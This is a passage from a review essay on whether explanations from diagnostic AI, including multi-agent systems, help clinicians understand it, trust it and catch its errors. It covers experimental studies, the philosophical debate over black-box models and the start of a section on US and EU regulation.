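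In the last phase, the screen also showed the AI's certainty, which the researchers had adjusted to reflect its accuracy more closely. Low certainty was therefore a useful warning, but it had no visible effect on the clinicians' trust in the diagnoses, which averaged 6.95 when certainty was high and 6.96 when it was low. The clinicians' confidence in their own diagnoses was only slightly lower when the AI's certainty was low, at 7.69 compared with 7.82.

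### Understanding, trust and prediction

Studies of explanations often combine three separate outcomes: whether clinicians say they understand the system, whether they trust it, and whether they can predict its output or correct its errors. A clinician can do any of these without the others. For example, the pneumonia model gave patients with asthma a lower risk of dying. A doctor might find its explanations clear and be willing to follow its advice, yet wrongly expect the risk score to rise when she adds asthma to a patient's record. Researchers would discover this misunderstanding only if they asked her how the score would change.

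| Study | Saying one understands | Trust | Predicting or correcting the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues, 14 intensive-care clinicians | Interviews | Interviews | No test |
| Wu and colleagues, 16 HIV clinic staff | Survey and interviews | Survey and interviews | No test |
| Kelly and colleagues, 5 psychologists | Interviews, and how they read the charts aloud | Interviews | No test |
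| Rahdari and colleagues, 12 US clinicians | Comments while working and in interviews | Comments on the model's answers | No test |
| Chanda and colleagues, 116 clinicians | No result reported | A score for each image | No test of prediction; a count of how often they accepted wrong diagnoses |

The HIV study shows that a rating of explainability can reveal little about what staff understand. Staff rated the mock-up just under 4 out of 5 for explainability and transparency, and similarly for trust. But its explanation screen displayed unedited output from LIME, including the database's variable names. Its timeline numbered the patient's visits without giving dates, and at least one participant did not know how to interpret the numbers. One participant wanted to know how the program calculated the risk, which was not shown on the screen. Some of the staff who trusted AI most gave no detailed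 reason.

None of these five studies tested whether clinicians could understand a multi-agent trace. Four used models that made a single prediction, and the fifth used a language model that answered the clinicians' questions. The literature search in Rosenbacke's review ended before MedAgents and MDAgents appeared in 2024, and the physicians in Microsoft's 2025 study of MAI-DxO did not read the panel's discussion.

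The findings on conflicting explanations may not carry over to a trace, because agents can disagree about the diagnosis itself. The Australian clinicians saw two explanations of the same correct prediction. In the invented case of the man with the plaster cast, the trace contains two different diagnoses. A doctor who scans it for confirmation of pneumonia will find it in the first two agents' opinions and may stop before reaching the third agent's request for a CT scan.

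Researchers could test the clinician's understanding by giving her the full trace and asking what the system would have answered if the laboratory agent had changed its vote. If she understood how the system combined the opinions, she would say "pulmonary embolism".

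## Do explanations help clinicians diagnose better and catch the AI's errors?

A doctor who can predict an AI system's answers understands something about it, but her patients need her to make fewer mistakes. To test whether explanations help with this, researchers give clinicians cases with known diagnoses and vary what they show beside the AI's answer.

Average scores from these experiments can mislead, so the results are much more informative when researchers separate the cases the AI got right from those it got wrong. Suppose an AI is right in 80 of 100 cases, and explanations lead doctors to accept an extra tenth of its answers, whether right or wrong. The doctors gain up to eight correct diagnoses and lose up to two. Their average improves, although they are no better at telling good advice from bad. If the AI were right in only 40 cases, they would gain up to four correct diagnoses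 and lose up to six.

### Radiologists and three kinds of advice

In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026), Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues asked 101 US radiologists to type in a diagnosis for each of 20 cases, based on a few lines of history and one or two CT or MRI images. The researchers randomly assigned them to work alone or with advice from an early-2024 version of GPT-4. The advice was a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five diagnoses with a short justification for each, or a single diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

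| Advice | GPT-4's own accuracy | Radiologists' gain over working alone | Followed the AI when it was right | Followed the AI when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brief answer | 75% | 5.0 points | 81.2–90.1% | 25.0–30.6% |
| List of five | 65% for its first choice | 2.5 points | 75.0–87.7% | 63.3–80.0% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 90.8–94.0% | 30.4% |

The ranges cover cases with sound explanations and cases with faulty ones. Only the 12.2-point gain was statistically significant. Step-by-step reasoning also beat the brief answer by 7.2 points and the list by 9.7.

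Spitzer and colleagues attribute the gain to radiologists being better able to judge whether GPT-4 was right. The last column supports this when step-by-step reasoning is compared with the list, but not when it is compared with the brief answer, because radiologists followed wrong advice about as often with step-by-step reasoning as with the brief answer, which gave almost no explanation. They also followed correct diagnoses slightly more often when the reasoning was faulty (94.0%) than when it was sound (90.8%), which would be surprising if they were checking each step.

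Some of the gain probably came from more accurate advice. Asking GPT-4 to reason step by step also changed its diagnoses, and it got 16 of the 20 cases right, compared with 15 for the brief answer and 13 for the first item on the list. One extra correct answer could add up to five points to a radiologist's score. Step-by-step reasoning kept its advantage after a statistical adjustment for this difference in accuracy, but it had no significant advantage in the cases where all three formats were equally right or equally wrong. In those cases, radiologists scored 94.0% with step-by-step reasoning, 95.8% with the list, 89.6% with the brief answer and 77.6% alone. Spitzer and colleagues point out that this comparison leaves out the cases where the advice could make the most difference.

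Each group had only 23 to 30 radiologists. After adjustment for the radiologists' experience and computer skills, the advantage over the brief answer was no longer significant at the usual 5% level.

The results for the list are more worrying. GPT-4's first choice was wrong in seven cases, and in three of them the correct diagnosis was second on the list. Even so, radiologists usually gave the wrong first choice as their own answer. The researchers suggest that a list of five diagnoses looks complete, so readers stop thinking of others. But GPT-4 made its mistakes on different cases in each format, and the 30.4% for step-by-step reasoning comes from only four cases. The list's mistakes may have been harder to spot, and some radiologists might have made the same ones without any advice.

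### Family doctors and skin photographs

A 2025 preprint, *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, seems to point the other way. Xu, Hu and colleagues (a different team from the Xu and colleagues who altered models' chains of thought) showed each of 153 primary care physicians 12 photographs of skin conditions, without any patient history, and asked for up to three diagnoses per photograph.

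Every physician saw the AI's prediction and its confidence. Some saw nothing else, while others also saw a heat map, similar images with the same diagnosis, or a written explanation. An image classifier made the predictions, and a separate language model, GPT-4V, then wrote the written explanations. The predictions therefore did not depend on the type of explanation, so this experiment compares formats more cleanly than the radiology experiment does.

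Physicians' accuracy rose by 25.8 points with the prediction alone and by 17.7 points with a written explanation, the smallest gain of the four formats. But the 8.1-point difference between these two was not statistically significant (p = 0.268). If both formats helped equally, chance would produce a gap at least this large in more than a quarter of such experiments.

*Nature Medicine* published the study in August 2026 under a new title, with the same result for physicians. Digital Health Insights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) gives the same two figures and notes that the difference was not significant. Zewe's MIT News article, *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, says that clinicians "performed best when given only a model's prediction" but omits this caveat. The experiment gives no sign that written explanations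 improved physicians' accuracy, but it doesn't establish that they reduced it.

Wrong advice hardly changed physicians' accuracy, and Xu and colleagues also conclude from this that physicians resisted the AI's errors. But accuracy doesn't measure whether the AI persuaded them, because a physician who replaces her own wrong diagnosis with the AI's wrong diagnosis is wrong both times. Without AI, physicians named the correct condition first in only 11.5% of cases on average. If they did about as badly on the photographs that the AI got wrong, nearly nine in ten of their answers were wrong before they saw any advice. To measure persuasion, the researchers would have to count how often physicians switched to the AI's wrong answer.

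The physicians also didn't use much of the AI's good advice. The AI was right about 79% of the time, but with its help, the diagnosis they listed first was correct in only about 33% of cases. One of their three diagnoses was correct in about 60% of cases, so they often listed the right condition without putting it first. Some of their apparent resistance to bad advice may have been reluctance to take any advice.

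To separate the effect of experience from that of the task, the researchers gave 320 medical students the same photographs. The students appeared more deferential to the AI than the physicians did. But the researchers classed people as deferential if all their correct answers were on photographs that the AI also got right. A student who ignored the AI but couldn't diagnose the photographs it got wrong would count as deferential. The definition also helps explain why deferential participants were less accurate before they saw the AI's advice.

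Written explanations had one clear benefit for physicians, whose confidence matched their accuracy better (a correlation of 0.494, compared with 0.084 without AI). A doctor who knows when she is unsure can order another test or ask a dermatologist, though this experiment didn't offer those options.

### How often the AI has to be right

The same team asked 623 people without medical training to tell melanomas from harmless moles. Each person saw 12 photographs, and the AI classified ten of them correctly. Participants were correct 69.7% of the time without the AI, so wrong advice could have reduced their accuracy considerably.

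| What they saw with the prediction | Change when the AI was right | Change when the AI was wrong | Overall change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | +8.6 points | −14.6 points | +4.8 points |
| Heat map | +9.5 points | −15.3 points | +5.5 points |
| Similar images | +10.9 points | −17.0 points | +6.3 points |
| Written explanation | +13.4 points | −21.1 points | +7.7 points |

The explanation formats that helped people most when the AI was right also misled them most when it was wrong. Written explanations did better overall because the AI gave five right answers for every wrong one, not because they helped people tell right answers from wrong ones.

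These figures make it possible to estimate how accurate an AI must be before its advice helps. If the AI is right with probability p, advice with a written explanation changes a person's average accuracy by

13.4 × p − 21.1 × (1 − p)

The gain is zero when p = 21.1 ÷ (13.4 + 21.1), or about 0.61, so the advice helps only if the AI is right more than about 61% of the time. At the experiment's 83.3%, the formula gives a gain of about 7.7 points, as in the table.

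The 61% figure comes from comparing an AI that explains itself in writing with no AI at all. A developer whose program already displays a prediction needs to know the effect of adding the text. When the AI was right, the text added 4.8 points to the benefit of showing the prediction alone (13.4 − 8.6), and when the AI was wrong, it added 6.5 points to the harm (21.1 − 14.6). By these figures, adding the text helps on balance if the AI is right more than about 58% of the time.

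Most commercial programs would claim to be well above either threshold, but the calculation treats every mistake as equally serious. If the mistakes that wrong advice causes do twice as much harm as those that right advice prevents, the 61% threshold rises to 76%. An overall accuracy figure can also hide a group of patients for whom the AI does badly. For example, if a program were right about 85% of all moles but only 55% of unusual ones, its written explanations would raise lay users' accuracy overall but lower it by about two percentage points for unusual moles.

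The calculation also assumes that people would react to each answer the same way no matter how often the AI was wrong. In practice, they might become more suspicious if they were told about several mistakes. In Zewe's article, Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of the researchers, says that wrong advice hurt people more than right advice helped them, and that the overall gain depended on having very good models.

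Few of the written explanations mentioned signs that weren't in the photograph, but they more often exaggerated real ones. In one case, the classifier labelled an unusual but harmless mole as a melanoma, and the explanation cited its uneven shape, border and colour. These are standard warning signs, and a dermatologist would know how far a harmless mole can show them, but a lay reader could see in the photograph that the mole's two halves didn't match and take this as confirmation of melanoma.

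### When a good explanation accompanies a wrong answer

An explanation can help a doctor catch an error only if it looks worse when the answer is wrong. Kayser, Menzat and colleagues tested this in *Fool Me Once?* (2024) with 85 doctors and medical students who were trained to read chest X-rays but were not specialist radiologists. Each participant looked at 80 X-rays and decided whether a finding suggested by an AI, such as pneumonia, was present. The AI was right 70% of the time. It gave no explanation for 20 of the X-rays, a written explanation for 20, a heat map for 20, and both for the other 20.

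Averaged over all the X-rays, the type of explanation made no significant difference. But when the AI was wrong, participants were 7.3 points less accurate with text alone than with text and a heat map, and 6.2 points less accurate than with a heat map alone.

Three radiologists had also rated how much of each explanation was factually correct, regardless of whether the AI's conclusion was correct. An explanation can describe a hazy area accurately and still attribute it to the wrong disease. When the AI was wrong but its explanation was largely accurate, participants were 10.1 points more likely to agree with the AI than without an explanation. Checking each statement against the image would not have protected them, because most of the statements were true.

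Combining text with a heat map worked best when a good explanation accompanied a right answer or a poor explanation accompanied a wrong one. In those cases, the combination raised accuracy by 6.3 points compared with no explanation. Participants seem to have noticed when the text and the coloured area gave poor support for the finding. When a good explanation accompanied a wrong answer, or a poor explanation accompanied a right one, participants generally did better with no explanation.

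The participants' preferences were a poor guide to what helped them. They ranked text highest on average and heat maps lowest, and judged the AI with heat maps to be 17% less accurate than the AI with text. Kayser and colleagues had told them they were using four different AI models, but the same classifier made all the predictions.

Wrong advice can also mislead physicians. In another 2024 experiment, 220 US physicians, 132 of them radiologists and most still in training, each read eight chest X-rays with simulated AI advice that was right for six and wrong for two. The researchers chose the two at random for each physician, so every X-ray appeared sometimes with right advice and sometimes with wrong. This avoids the problem that a real AI's mistakes may fall on harder cases.

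When the AI's advice was correct, the physicians' accuracy was 92.8% if boxes marked the relevant areas and 85.3% if the screen showed a typical example of the disease. When the advice was wrong, accuracy was 23.6% with boxes and 26.1% with examples, which was not a significant difference. One X-ray showed a dislocated joint between the collarbone and the breastbone. All 75 physicians who saw correct advice with boxes diagnosed it correctly, but only three of 23 did when the advice and boxes wrongly indicated a thickened patch in the lining of the lung.

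The experiment had no group without explanations, so it can't show whether either kind was better than none. But it gives good reason to doubt that medical training alone protects doctors from being misled by a wrong answer. The boxes also shortened the time physicians spent on the advice, whether it was right or wrong.

### What the averages include

The results were more favourable overall in the imaging review by Ud Din and colleagues. Of 34 studies that directly measured diagnosis or other decisions, 23 reported an improvement, six had mixed results, four found no effect and one found harm.

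Some of those improvements came from the AI's predictions rather than its explanations. One of the 23 studies tested 35 neurosurgeons on 25 brain scans. They scored 82.5% alone, 87.7% with the AI's prediction, and 88.5% with both the prediction and a heat map. The review reports the full six-point rise, but the heat map added only 0.8 points, which was not significant. Studies that compare explained AI with no AI can't separate the effect of the explanation from the effect of the prediction.

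Only six studies directly tested whether explanations made doctors safer, for example by including cases the AI had misclassified. Two found that explanations helped, two found harm, one had mixed results and one found no effect. In one study that found harm, clinicians agreed with the AI on 86% of the cases that researchers had chosen because the AI was wrong. In the other, 28 clinicians assessing breast cancer became less accurate as the explanations grew more detailed.

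This research is also uneven in quality. Nearly two-thirds of the 51 studies had ten clinicians or fewer, and the reviewers rated about 60% as having a high risk of bias. In one of the stronger studies, 45 physicians in a working emergency department used an AI with heat maps in real time. The model was accurate, but the physicians did not change their diagnoses. Explanations that influence doctors in online experiments may have no effect during a busy shift.

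Better evidence comes from comparing the same AI with and without explanations. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, a 2025 study, made this comparison with 76 dermatologists. Their balanced accuracy, the average of the share of melanomas they caught and the share of harmless moles they cleared, was 79.9% with the AI's diagnosis alone and 82.7% when they also saw its explanations. The gain was statistically significant. Chanda and colleagues found no significant gain in an earlier experiment with a similar system.

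The 2.8-point average covers 34 dermatologists who did better with explanations, 20 who did worse and 22 who did not change. Some of these differences are due to chance, since anyone's score varies from one set of images to another. We can't tell from the average whether the 20 who did worse had followed convincing explanations of wrong diagnoses, so we also can't tell how the same explanations would perform with a less accurate AI.

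### Committing to a diagnosis first

Hospitals can also change when a doctor sees the AI's answer. If she records her own diagnosis first, the AI can't influence it. In the skin experiments, half the participants worked in this order. The others saw the AI's advice first, answered, and then reconsidered with the advice hidden.

Whether the AI's answer came first made no significant difference to final accuracy for physicians or lay people. Even so, the researchers describe their results as clear evidence for letting the human go first, based on the share of deferential participants. Among physicians with written explanations, that share was 19 percentage points higher when the AI's answer came first. Lead author Orson Xu calls this pattern a form of automation bias in *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from his department, Columbia DBMI. He may be right, but the measure has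 the flaw described earlier, and it can't distinguish a physician who deferred to the AI from one who found the photographs too difficult.

Showing advice early may also help. Spitzer and colleagues cite earlier research in which suggestions improved accuracy if doctors saw them before forming a hypothesis but had little effect afterwards. A doctor who has already settled on pneumonia may reject a suggestion of embolism whether or not it is correct. The best order probably depends on whether doctors more often accept a given system's mistakes or reject its good advice. The physicians who reached 33% accuracy with help from an AI that was right 79% of the time had more to gain from accepting its good advice than from rejecting its mistakes.

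Having doctors record a diagnosis before they see the AI's answer is useful even if it doesn't improve accuracy. If a doctor writes "embolism" and then changes it to "pneumonia" after seeing the answer, the hospital has a record of a change that the AI may have prompted. It can later count how many of these changes were improvements.

Other designs, called frictional AI, make advice harder to accept without thinking. Two studies in the imaging review found a safety benefit. One used frictional AI, and the other used "judicial" explanations, which present contrasting arguments, as two lawyers would in court. Both designs were meant to prevent automation bias, whereas most explanations argue only for the AI's own answer.

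A program could also criticise the doctor's reasoning. Xu and colleagues propose that when a doctor's first diagnosis differs from the AI's, the system should show her similar cases or features that conflict with her diagnosis. For the man with the plaster cast, it might point out that a small patch of pneumonia would not explain such low oxygen. They also suggest asking for a second human opinion whenever the AI greatly changes a doctor's mind. They did not test either idea, and when the AI is wrong, its confident criticism could mislead a doctor as easily as its confident explanations.

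### Why the results conflict

The two main experiments differ most clearly in how much their participants could check. The radiologists had an average of 13.6 years of medical experience and read the kinds of scans they work with. On the cases where all the formats agreed, they scored 77.6% without help. The primary care physicians had to name skin diseases from photographs and were nearly always wrong without help. A written argument is of little use to someone who can't judge it, and a physician in that position would often be most accurate if she copied a good AI's answer. An explanation that makes her hesitate could then lower her score.

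The explanations were also produced in different ways. In the radiology experiment, GPT-4 wrote the reasoning and the diagnosis together, and whenever its step-by-step diagnosis was wrong, its explanation was wrong too. A radiologist could therefore have found an error in the text, though it's not clear that many did. In the skin experiments, one model had to justify a prediction that another had already made, and the researchers acknowledge that their instructions may have encouraged a confident tone. Neither kind of explanation necessarily described what had determined the answer, but the second kind was especially likely to make a reasonable case for a wrong answer.

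The studies also differ in the comparison they use to judge whether explanations help. Almost any advice from an accurate AI looks useful when compared with clinicians working alone. The benefit of adding an explanation to the AI's prediction is smaller and less consistent: a gain of 2.8 points for the dermatologists in the eye-tracking study, a gain of 0.8 for the neurosurgeons, and a non-significant loss of 8.1 for the primary care physicians. The radiologists had the largest gain, 7.2 points, but they were also given better diagnoses along with the explanations.

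The evidence that explanations help clinicians catch errors is even weaker. Text explanations alone made errors harder to catch on chest X-rays, but adding a heat map avoided this harm. Step-by-step reasoning made little difference to the radiologists. None of the experiments independently varied expertise, the source of the explanation and the correctness of the advice on the same cases, so these reasons for the conflicting results are plausible but unproven.

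Every model in the two main experiments and *Fool Me Once* gave its advice without a discussion among agents, so the findings are difficult to apply to a multi-agent system. A multi-agent trace contains step-by-step reasoning, like the format that helped the radiologists most. But it may also name several competing diagnoses, like the format that helped them least, a list whose first item they tended to accept. The trace also includes a vote, which neither format had. In the case of the man with the plaster cast, a doctor who saw the 2–1 vote might take the disagreement as a reason to order the CT scan, or she might count it as two colleagues against one and start the antibiotics.

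## Must a system be understood if it has been shown to be accurate?

Explanations have so far done little to help clinicians catch an AI's errors, so a hospital might ask whether it needs them. It could test a system on thousands of patients and rely on it if the results were good, much as it does with a drug. Philosophers, computer scientists and ethicists have argued about this for most of the past decade, usually about "black box" models. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) defines a black box as a model that is either too complicated for anyone to follow or kept secret by a company.

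Hardly anyone in this debate objects to testing. The disagreement is about whether a doctor also needs to know what process produced the answer, and whether she could learn this from current explanations.

### The case for relying on test results

Grote (2023), in *The Allure of Simplicity*, gives the name "reliabilism" to the view that proven accuracy is enough. He doesn't accept it, but he sets out its main argument, which runs roughly as follows:

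1. Medicine often has treatments that work before anyone knows why.
2. Doctors justify these treatments with clinical trials, since a theory of how a treatment works is only indirect evidence that it does.
3. Deep learning is in the same position, because it finds associations that predict well without a causal theory behind them.
4. Medicine should therefore hold a model to the standard it uses for other treatments, preferably a randomised trial. If the model passes, its opacity is no reason to reject it.

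Many examples from medical history support the second premise. Doctors gave aspirin for pain long before anyone understood how it worked. Convincing theories have also done harm. For decades surgeons treated breast cancer by removing the whole breast and the muscle beneath it, on the theory that taking more tissue would stop the cancer from returning. Trials eventually showed that smaller operations worked just as well.

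*Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* (Durán and Jongsma, 2021) argues that a doctor's reasons for trusting an algorithm have to come from outside it. Suppose a hospital has an opaque program that classifies skin lesions and buys a second program to explain it with heat maps. The doctor knows no more about the inside of the second program than about the first, so she now needs a reason to believe the heat maps. According to the paper, she has good reason to believe a result if it comes from a process that gives trustworthy results most of the time. Evidence of such a process includes comparisons with known answers and experimental data, checks that a result isn't an artefact of the model, a record of earlier use, and expert judgement.

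This argument is a good objection to trusting a heat map because it looks sensible. But researchers can test an explanation method without seeing inside it, as they did when they scrambled a network's weights and checked whether the heat maps changed. By Durán and Jongsma's own standard, a method that passed enough of these tests would earn some trust. The argument also doesn't apply to a model simple enough to read directly, which needs no second program to explain it.

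Grote objects that the standard is too vague. It sets no minimum accuracy, so if the previous model was poor, a slightly better one might count as reliable.

Durán and Jongsma accept that a reliable diagnosis doesn't settle what to do. They describe an algorithm that predicts a dangerous infection in a premature baby. One doctor gives antibiotics immediately, while another waits for symptoms because the drugs have side effects. Both believe the prediction and are trying to be safe. Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021), in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, reply that such a choice may already be hidden in a program's recommendation. If the program recommends chemotherapy, the patient can't find out whether the recommendation puts a longer life ahead of less pain.

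### How far the comparison with drugs holds

Véliz and colleagues point out that aspirin works the same way from year to year, whereas many algorithms change as they receive new data. A model can also go wrong by staying the same while its surroundings change. In their example, an algorithm learns that people who live near a toxic factory tend to have more serious cancers, so it favours a severe diagnosis when one of their scans is ambiguous. The factory later closes and the extra risk disappears, but the algorithm still favours severe diagnoses for people who live there, and some of them have unnecessary surgery. Nobody notices, because once a tumour has been removed, nobody can tell whether it would have been harmless. Véliz and colleagues argue that only randomised trials would expose the mistake. Feature scores showing that the algorithm used the patient's postcode might have exposed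 it sooner.

How well a model works also depends on where it is used. Grote cites a model for diabetic eye disease that had outperformed specialists during development. When a hospital in Thailand used it, the model could not grade many of the photographs because the lighting was poor. He argues that doctors can often apply a drug trial's results in ordinary practice if the trial included the relevant groups of patients, but that a model that works at one hospital may fail at another in the same city.

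The contrast between drugs and AI is one of degree. Grote acknowledges that philosophers dispute how well the results of drug trials transfer, and antibiotics lose their effect as bacteria become resistant. But doctors usually have some idea of what could change a drug's effect, such as failing kidneys or a second medicine, whereas nobody at Mount Sinai suspected that its archive had reversed the colours of its emergency X-rays. The effects of AI updates are unpredictable too. GPT-5.5 scored lower than the older GPT-5 on the journal cases when both worked alone from a short prompt.

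The comparison with drugs implies more testing than its supporters usually ask for. A model needs new tests at each hospital and after each update, whereas one good trial may be enough for aspirin. *Can We Test AI Like We Test Drugs?* (Ratti and Zuchowski, 2025) uses the comparison as a "generative analogy" for working out what standards machine learning should meet.

None of this shows that doctors need explanations, since retesting might be enough. Grote himself says that transparency is neither necessary nor sufficient for a model to work well in new places. Developers could train the model on more varied data or remove misleading clues from the images, but privacy rules limit the data, and there are too many clues to remove. Some networks that seemed to detect Covid-19 on chest X-rays relied on text markers, image edges and the position of patients' shoulders. Developers can use an explanation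 that reveals such a clue to decide what to test next, even if doctors on the ward never see the explanation.

### Explanations that reassure too much

*Beware explanations from AI in health care* (Babic, Gerke and colleagues, *Science*, 2021) argues that requiring explanations could make care worse. A post-hoc explanation usually comes from a second, simpler algorithm that imitates the black box's outputs. The imitation can't be perfect, because otherwise the hospital could use it instead of the black box. Its reasons may therefore not be the ones that produced the diagnosis, and a doctor who reads them gains only "ersatz understanding", the false impression that she knows how the model works.

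Babic and colleagues add that changing a few pixels may produce a very different explanation of nearly the same image. After a mistake, an investigator who trusted the explanation could look for the cause in the wrong place. If regulators allowed only models that were easy to explain, developers might have to give up accuracy in fields such as image reading and genetics. They would prefer well-designed trials of how a device performs when its intended users operate it, at least when the risk is high.

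Critics are right that explanations imitate the model, but an incomplete explanation can still be true. "Asthma lowers the predicted risk" leaves out nearly everything about the pneumonia model, yet it would have been enough to stop a hospital from sending patients with asthma home. Rudin's blunt claim that "Explanations must be wrong" is therefore too strong. Santa Clara University's *Beyond Explainability* repeats that claim for SHAP, LIME and GradCAM.

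*In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2025) bases its reply on this kind of partial knowledge. It accepts that explanations may not reproduce a model's exact reasoning, but argues that they can improve users' working knowledge of the model, make teams of clinicians and AI more accurate, and help clinicians justify their decisions. The claim about working knowledge is the strongest. The claim about accuracy is empirical, and experiments have found small and inconsistent gains over showing the AI's prediction alone. An explanation need not be faithful to the model to help justify a decision, since a swollen calf is a good reason to suspect a clot whether or not the model used it.

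Babic and colleagues also suggest letting users change the input and see how the output changes, as a doctor does when she deletes "probably a clot" from the file and runs the case again. That way, she doesn't have to rely on the model's own explanation of its output.

### Models that people can read

Rudin agrees that post-hoc explanations mislead, but concludes instead that, for high-stakes decisions, developers should build models that people can read in the first place. She argues that simple models usually perform about as well as complex ones when the data consist of meaningful items, such as age or a blood test, although many assume that readable models are less accurate. Users of a readable model can also see what it leaves out, so they can judge how far to adjust its answer.

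Her main example is COMPAS, a secret scoring system that US courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. It needs more than 130 items of information. A three-rule model based on age, sex and earlier offences was about as accurate on records from one Florida county. Long forms also make typing errors more likely. If each of 130 items has a 1% chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one error is 1 − 0.99¹³⁰, or about 73%.

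The three rules came from a program that searched for the list with the lowest value of

share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

The developer chooses λ. At 0.01, the program adds a rule only if it reduces errors by at least one percentage point.

Rudin proposes that nobody should deploy a black box for certain high-stakes decisions if an equally accurate readable model exists. A weaker version would require developers to report how well readable methods perform on the same task.

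Her claim about accuracy fits the pneumonia records, where Caruana's readable model did at least as well as the others. But she is too confident about X-rays. She writes that an interpretable model, or even an explainable one, would have revealed that the Mount Sinai network relied on equipment, but a heat map could not have singled out the reversed colours.

Scans and free text are the hardest cases for her position, since they aren't short lists of meaningful items. Grote thinks simple models may not be feasible there and prefers deep learning with some readable parts as a compromise. One network for mammograms, for example, is modelled on how radiologists reason from earlier cases. He also cites research in which people struggled to find faults even in simple models because they had too much information to take in.

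A readable model might be worth having even if it were less accurate. Suppose a black box is right for 90 patients in 100 and a readable model for 86. If doctors catch one of the black box's 10 mistakes and six of the readable model's 14, without rejecting any right answers, 92 patients get the right diagnosis with the readable model and 91 with the black box. The evidence so far on whether doctors would catch that many more mistakes is not encouraging. Babic and colleagues, who otherwise favour accuracy, make an exception for fairness. If a program decides who gets one of a limited number of dialysis machines, they would accept a less accurate model so that everyone could know the rules in advance.

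### Reasons that a patient can question

Other arguments start from what doctors owe their patients. *Explainability for artificial intelligence in healthcare* examines explainability against four principles of medical ethics: respecting the patient's autonomy, doing good, avoiding harm and being just. The argument from autonomy is that patients can't properly accept or refuse a treatment without knowing the reasons for it. The argument from responsibility is that doctors must answer for their recommendations, and can't do so when they rely on a black box because they can't assess its advice.

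Durán and Jongsma reject the last two steps. They note that doctors use MRI scanners without fully understanding them and still take responsibility for the results. But a radiologist interprets the scanner's image herself, while a diagnostic program gives her a conclusion. If her only evidence for that conclusion is the program's record of accuracy, she can take responsibility for the decision to use the program but hardly for the particular diagnosis.

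Their reply on autonomy is stronger. A program that offers only one treatment takes away the patient's choice even if its workings are completely open, while listing several treatments with their risks restores some of that choice. The doctor then has to explain the treatments, not the algorithm. Grote similarly thinks that interpreting a model's explanations would burden patients too much, and proposes that the doctor instead tell them in general terms how the model works.

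*Critical Engagement* (2025) defends transparency as a benefit to the doctor. If she can see how a model reached its recommendation, she can decide whether to keep or change her judgement, which improves her practice. The explanation must be faithful, however, or she could learn a rule that the model never used. *When is black-box AI justifiable to use in healthcare?* (2025) counts explainability as one reason among several and denies that it must take priority over the others. That seems right when the doctor can confirm the diagnosis with a scan, but much less so when the treatment is dangerous and the program's answer is the only evidence.

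### Whether doctors are black boxes too

A doctor often recognises a disease before she can say how, and the reasons she gives afterwards may not be what led her to it. In a 2025 post on the BMJ's medical ethics blog, *Are ‘AI doctors’ becoming more transparent than human ones?*, Zohny suggests that AI may now be more transparent than doctors are. His example is Google's AMIE, in which one agent talks to the patient and another reasons about the case, writes out its steps and cites clinical guidelines.

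Zohny calls this "reasoning transparency" and distinguishes it from "mechanistic transparency", which is insight into the model's internal workings. In a blinded study with simulated patients, reviewers found that 89% to 93% of AMIE's treatment recommendations followed guidelines, compared with 75% to 81% of the physicians'. They preferred AMIE's plans in 42% of cases and the physicians' in 8%. These results show that AMIE wrote good plans, but not that it accurately explained how it arrived at them. Zohny acknowledges that AMIE's visible reasoning may be partly justification after the fact, and puts more weight on its citations, which readers can check.

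People have limited insight into their own thinking, so it would be unfair to demand a perfect account from a model when no doctor could give one. But medicine doesn't rely on doctors' explanations alone. As Zohny says, patients also trust doctors' training, professional norms and willingness to explain when asked. A doctor can lose her licence, and her mistakes affect only her own patients, while the same fault in a widely used model can affect thousands.

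Colleagues can also anticipate a doctor's mistakes more easily than an AI system's. Grote cites research in which image networks, unlike people, relied more on texture than on shape. A tired radiologist might miss a small tumour, but she won't base a pneumonia diagnosis on the hospital's filing system. Some philosophers add that technical faults result from designers' choices, so other people must be able to examine them. The comparison with doctors therefore justifies a lower standard for explaining an AI system, but not for checking it.

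### When the agents' discussion is readable

Most of these arguments concern a single opaque model. A multi-agent system also produces a written discussion that anyone can read, though the discussion may not show what determined each agent's opinion. In the invented case of the man with the plaster cast, two agents chose pneumonia, and the third asked twice for a CT scan to look for a clot.

A reliabilist would have the hospital test the whole system, with the same models, instructions and method of combining opinions that it will use on the ward. The doctor wouldn't need to read the agents' discussion. The tests could also record how often the system is wrong when its agents split 2–1. If it were wrong three times as often in those cases as when they all agree, a split vote would be a useful warning, even if nobody knew why any agent voted as it did.

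Babic and colleagues noted part of the problem in 2021: an AI system may contain several black boxes, and an investigator would have to piece together a partial explanation of each. The trace improves on this in one respect, because it records what each agent received and wrote. The danger of ersatz understanding comes from the reasons the agents give. "Pneumonia is more common" reads like the reason the imaging agent kept its vote, but it may not be.

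Nobody can read a large language model the way they can read Rudin's three rules, but designers can still make the system's last step readable. A fixed rule, such as "report every diagnosis that any agent still supports", can be inspected, unlike a synthesizer's choice of what to include. Developers could also follow Rudin's weaker proposal by reporting how a single agent, or an older program such as DXplain, performs on the same cases.

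The patient can question the diagnosis without a full account of the system. He has to know that a clot is still possible, that his recent cast makes it more likely, and that a scan could confirm it or rule it out. His doctor can confirm the cast from the record. She needs to see the third agent's objection but doesn't need to know what caused the imaging agent's vote.

A doctor may not always have the agents' discussion to consult. *The AI Black Box* (2025), an article from Massachusetts General Hospital, calls readable reasoning a "fragile gift" because current models have to write out their steps to solve hard problems, and later ones may not need to. If agents exchanged numerical codes instead of sentences, the system might remain just as accurate, but a doctor could no longer find the request for a CT scan in the trace.

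## What do the law and regulators require a clinician to be able to review?

American and European law both require some developers to give doctors enough information to review the software's advice, but neither specifically requires developers to show doctors the discussion among a system's agents. In the United States, software must provide this information to avoid regulation as a medical device. In the European Union, the requirement will apply to most commercial diagnostic AI from August 2028.

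### The American exemption

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software as a medical device if its maker intends it for diagnosing or treating disease. In 2016, Congress exempted some clinical decision support through the 21st Century Cures Act. To qualify, software must meet four conditions:

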